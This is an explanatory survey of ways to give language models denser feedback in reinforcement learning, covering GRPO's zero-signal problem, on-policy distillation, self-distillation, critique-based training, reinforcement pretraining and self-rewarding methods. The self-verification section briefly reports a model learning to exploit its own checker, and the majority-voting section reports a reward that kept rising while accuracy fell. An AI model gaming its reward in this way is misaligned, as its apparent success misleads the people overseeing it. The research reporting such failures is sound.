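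Others disagree about the imitation stage. Pantograph argues that models generalise less well if they learn to pursue goals only after pretraining, so it builds goals into pretraining. Jin (2026), in *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, argues that pretraining cannot produce a general-purpose robot and proposes scaling up robots' experience instead.

Self-supervised RL could still fit into Vedder's plan. A simulated robot that has learned the basics by imitation could practise reaching goals drawn from its own attempts, so developers would not have to write a reward for every task.

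## How can language models get more feedback from each attempt?

A pass-or-fail reward gives a language model almost nothing to learn from on a problem it almost never solves. Researchers have tried to fix this with feedback from stronger models, error messages, written critiques and ordinary text. They have also tried rewarding a model for agreeing with itself.

### When every attempt fails

GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If one answer in eight is right, the average is 0.125, so the right answer gets an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong one gets −0.125. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing. The same happens if all eight are right. With a pass rate of p, the share of groups without a signal is

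p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

At a pass rate of 1 per cent, about 92 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain no success and so provide no signal. Groups of 64 would reduce this to 53 per cent but require eight times as many attempts. At a pass rate of 50 per cent, fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight lack a signal, but at 99 per cent the share is again about 92 per cent, because every attempt in those groups is correct. Fewer and fewer questions therefore provide a signal as a model improves, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns.

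This can stop training almost completely. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a run in which 85 per cent of groups had no signal at the worst point. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), models did worse when they failed every attempt on a larger share of problems (correlation −0.86). But weak models fail more often anyway, so the correlation does not show that the missing signal held them back.

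*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one remedy, DAPO, which discards groups of answers that all received the same reward and samples new ones. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, DAPO would have to generate about 13 groups of eight answers (104 in total) for each useful group. Another method, RL-ZVP, uses the model's uncertainty about each token to construct an update even when all the rewards are equal, but the only outside information is still whether the answers passed or failed.

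Extra training targets that an algorithm computes from the model alone add no facts about the task. The main methods differ in what they bring in from outside:

| Method | What scores an answer | Outside information |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | Another model's probability for each token | What the other model knows |
| Self-distillation (SDPO) | The same model, after it sees the result | Error messages and test results |
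| RL from text feedback | A written critique and a reward | What the critic knows, and whether the answer was right |
| Reinforcement pretraining | The next token in a text | The text |
| Majority voting or confidence | The model's own answers or probabilities | None |
| Self-verification | The model's own check of its answer | None, unless a program does the checking |

### A teacher that scores every token

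In distillation, a student model usually learns to imitate answers that a teacher model wrote, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation uses the student's answers instead. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes it as follows:

1. The student answers a question.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates the probability it would have given each token, based on the text before it.
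3. Each token gets an advantage equal to the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. A policy gradient update then adjusts the student according to these advantages.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −3.3 bits. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is about +0.26 bits.

In one example, the student had to work out how many ice cubes were left in a hot frying pan. It did the arithmetic but didn't account for the ice melting. The tokens that began misleading lines of reasoning got the largest penalties, while the wrong answer got none because it followed predictably from the reasoning before it. A pass-or-fail reward would have penalised every token equally.

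Thinking Machines Lab reports large savings, but each comparison has a catch:

| Comparison | Reported saving | Catch |
|---|---|---|
| Copying what RL had taught the same model | 7 to 10 times fewer updates, 50 to 100 times less compute | The RL run had to come first, to produce the teacher |
| Results from the developers of Qwen3 | 1,800 GPU hours instead of 17,920 | The figure presumably excludes training the teacher |
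| Raising a score on AIME, the mathematics competition, from 60 to 70 per cent | 9 to 30 times less compute than supervised fine-tuning | The cost of fine-tuning is an extrapolation |

The first comparison is the best test of denser feedback, because both methods started from the same model and trained LoRA adapters of the same size. RL took 70 updates to reach its final score, and distillation matched that score in fewer than 10. This doesn't show that distillation could have replaced RL, though. Thinking Machines Lab argues that RL uses most of its compute to search for a strategy that works, whereas distillation only has to copy the strategy once RL has found it.

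Dense feedback can also help a model learn more from each question. A student model that wrote 5,120 answers to a single calculus problem came close to its teacher's score on AIME. With RL, a model that practises one question this much often memorises the answer.

However, scoring more tokens does not always help. In *DIAL-OPD* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters reached 38.4 per cent accuracy when it trained on a random 80 per cent of the tokens in each answer, but only 30.2 per cent when it trained on all of them. In another test, training on 10 per cent of the tokens worked nearly as well as training on all of them, so much of the extra feedback must have been redundant or even harmful.

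According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the teacher must also have abilities that the student's training did not cover, not just a higher test score, and the two must reason in compatible ways.

### The same model as its own teacher

The most capable models have no stronger model to learn from. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the model itself as the teacher, after showing it what went wrong. Their method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. On programming problems, it works like this:

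1. The model writes several answers to a problem.
2. A program runs each answer and reports any error, such as a division by zero, with the line number and the input that caused it.
3. The algorithm adds the error message to the question, along with a correct answer from the same group if there is one.
4. With this information in view, the model recalculates its probabilities at every position in its original answer. It does not write a new answer.
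5. Training moves the probabilities the model gives without the extra information towards the recalculated ones.

In one example, the model had to write a function that returned all the numbers from 1 to n, and its code included n. The feedback was "Don't include n." When the model was given this feedback, its probabilities changed mainly where the code set the end of the range, which was what needed correcting.

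On 131 problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 41.2. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many answers. The models seem to have trained on the same problems they were scored on, with half of the tests available during training, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on new problems. GRPO had the same advantage, though.

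SDPO gives the model more information than GRPO does and assigns credit to individual tokens. To separate the two effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token scores in each answer, so that every token got the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, so the extra information helped. Scoring tokens separately improved the results further.

SDPO's lead over GRPO increased with model size. The lead was small at 0.6 billion parameters, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on an older Qwen model with 1.5 billion. A model must be able to interpret an error message to learn from it, and larger pretrained models are better at this. Extra parameters can therefore make feedback more useful, even if the model needs few of them to store what it learns.

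SDPO can also learn before its first success. Hübotter and colleagues chose nine problems on which the untrained model had less than a 3 per cent chance of succeeding even once in 64 attempts, then trained it with SDPO on one problem at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53 per cent of runs, compared with 42 per cent for sampling repeatedly from the untrained model and 36 per cent for showing the model its past feedback in one long conversation. GRPO would have learned nothing until its first success. A single round of feedback almost never led to a correct answer, so the error messages did not simply reveal the solutions.

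### When self-teaching goes wrong

Later studies found SDPO less reliable. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) compared SDPO with GRPO on five benchmarks, using the same size of Qwen3 model. GRPO's best average was 74.0 per cent and SDPO's was 71.1, the reverse of the original ranking. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), SDPO learned faster than GRPO at first, but its performance with a smaller Qwen3 model later collapsed on chemistry and materials science. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that the score of a model without earlier instruction training fell to zero within 20 updates on mathematics.

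The likely cause is that a model expresses less doubt when it has seen the solution. A student trained to match it may stop writing words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often come before a check or correction. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that removing too many of these expressions can harm reasoning even when every training answer is correct.

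*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned models on 800 of their own correct solutions, written without expressions of uncertainty. The training gave feedback on every token, but it taught the models a harmful habit of leaving out those expressions. A 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, fell from 80 to 43 per cent.

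*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that several common forms of self-distillation can converge to a policy that does not earn the highest possible reward. These methods train the model to match a better-informed copy of itself, which is a different objective from getting answers right.

Combining the two signals seems to work better. The routing study sends each answer to either GRPO or SDPO, depending on which suits it better, which raised the average to 77.4 per cent. *I-SDPO* (2026) uses self-teaching only for groups in which every answer gets the same reward, and GRPO for the rest, and it ended up more accurate than SDPO alone. Dense feedback therefore seems to help most when a model has no successes to learn from, and a plain reward may work better after that.

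### Learning from critiques

A critique can explain what is wrong with an answer when no error message is available. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* has a model answer a question, read a critique and try again. The aim is to improve the first answer, since users usually want a good answer without writing a critique.

The paper's first method trains the model to give its improved second answer in response to the original question alone. The algorithm compares the reward for each second attempt with the average reward for the first attempts. Suppose all eight first attempts fail and, after the critiques, all eight second attempts succeed. Each second attempt then gets an advantage of 1, so the model can learn from all eight. If the algorithm compared the second attempts with their own average, every advantage would be zero.

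The second method trains the model to predict the critique one token at a time, so a failed answer provides many training targets. The model also learns to criticise its own work.

The researchers tested both methods on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The table shows its accuracy on the first attempt, without a critique:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Learning from second answers | Predicting critiques |
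|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Finding the shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The gains were much larger on the puzzles, where the training and test questions were alike, than on mathematics. The first method did considerably worse when the researchers replaced each critique with only a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, so the content of the critiques mattered.

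The critic was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, almost 30 times as many as the student, so the results partly reflect knowledge transferred from a larger model. A person could write the critiques instead, but the experiments did not test this.

### Rewards from ordinary text

In reinforcement pretraining, the model reasons about what comes next in an existing text. The text supplies the right answer, so the method needs neither a teacher nor a program that checks answers.

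In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (RPT), Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason about a passage eight separate times, ending each time with a prediction of the next token. Each prediction earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The paper presents this as a cake with cherries all through it, in place of LeCun's single cherry on top. Because many tokens are easy to guess, the researchers trained only on those for which a smaller model's predictions were uncertain.

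The RPT experiments started with a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason. At first, reasoning made its text predictions much worse. On the easiest set of test tokens, its accuracy was 3.3 per cent with reasoning and 41.6 per cent without. RPT raised its accuracy with reasoning on these tokens to 45.1 per cent, and its average over all the test tokens matched that of a 32-billion-parameter model predicting without reasoning. After a further round of ordinary RL, the RPT-trained model scored 58.3 per cent, compared with 52.7 per cent for the original model after the same round.

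Reinforcement pre-training (RPT) turns ordinary text into a huge supply of questions with known answers. Each prediction still gets only a pass or a fail, so RPT does not provide more bits per attempt. Standard pretraining gets more information from each token and uses far less compute, but RPT trains the model to reason. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) applies the same idea to longer segments of text.

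Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, made the reward more detailed. They measure how much a piece of reasoning c helps the model predict the next token x:

r = log p(x | text, c) − log p̄(x | text)

Here p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that is not given the reasoning. If the reasoning raises the token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is 2 bits, and if it lowers the probability to 0.05, the reward is −1 bit. Two pieces of reasoning rarely have exactly the same effect, so a group of them almost always gives a training signal.

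With the same compute, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 42.9 per cent on mathematics and science tests after RLP and 35.7 per cent after RPT. This suggests that the more detailed reward helped, although the two methods also choose their training tokens differently. In another equal-compute comparison, RLP scored 43.4 per cent and standard pretraining scored 38.0 per cent, even though standard pretraining used 35 times as much text.

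Some of RLP's benefit fades with later training. RLP raised a 12-billion-parameter model's average score from 42.8 to 61.3 per cent, but the model's lead over a conventionally pretrained one was only 2.8 points after both went through supervised fine-tuning and ordinary RL. Later training would apparently have taught the model much of what it learned from RLP.

### Rewards from the model's own confidence

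Training would take even fewer resources if a model could reward itself. In majority voting, for example, the model answers a question several times and the algorithm treats the most common answer as correct. Other methods reward answers that the model gives a high probability. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five such rewards and found that all of them tend to raise the probability of answers that the model was already likely to give.

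The mathematics is simple for majority voting. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. An ideal update changes the odds to

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its previous version. With β = 1, a model that gives the majority answer 40 per cent of the time would do so 64 per cent of the time after one update, 83 per cent after two and 93 per cent after three. The right answer appears nowhere in the formula, so a wrong majority answer grows just as quickly.

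In experiments with a small Qwen3 model, majority voting at first matched or beat training with correct answers. This is possible because a pretrained model's most common answer is often right. Later, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Training collapsed after about 1,000 updates even in the most stable of the many settings tested. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer instead led to very short answers, and rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition.

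He et al. also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward. The model's preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, it became more certain of the answer it already preferred.

Models trained by majority voting on 512 or more problems collapsed, but those trained on 32 or 128 did not. Even when the majority answer was wrong on nearly all of 32 training problems, the model improved on other mathematics tests. The researchers suspect that training on such a small set changes the model only slightly. The model must have improved by making better use of what it already knew, because the votes provided almost no correct answers.

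### Checking an answer instead of voting on it

Self-verification worked better. He and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A solution may take many tries to find but only a little arithmetic to check. The model wrote a solution, then judged in a separate step whether it was correct, and that judgement became the reward.

About 200 updates into training, the judgements became less accurate as the model learned to exploit its own checker. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions well improved from just over 60 per cent to more than 80. The version without instruction training was less reliable and learned with only one of the two checking prompts tested.

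As with AlphaZero's search, extra computation replaces outside information. The model can already do enough arithmetic to check a solution, and training on those checks makes it better at finding one. This works only if the model can check answers more reliably than it can produce them.

A program that checks answers, such as a compiler or Lean, which checks mathematical proofs, does not become less reliable as the model's answers grow more sophisticated. But it may return only a pass or a fail, so a model that never passes needs more detail, such as an error message, to learn from.
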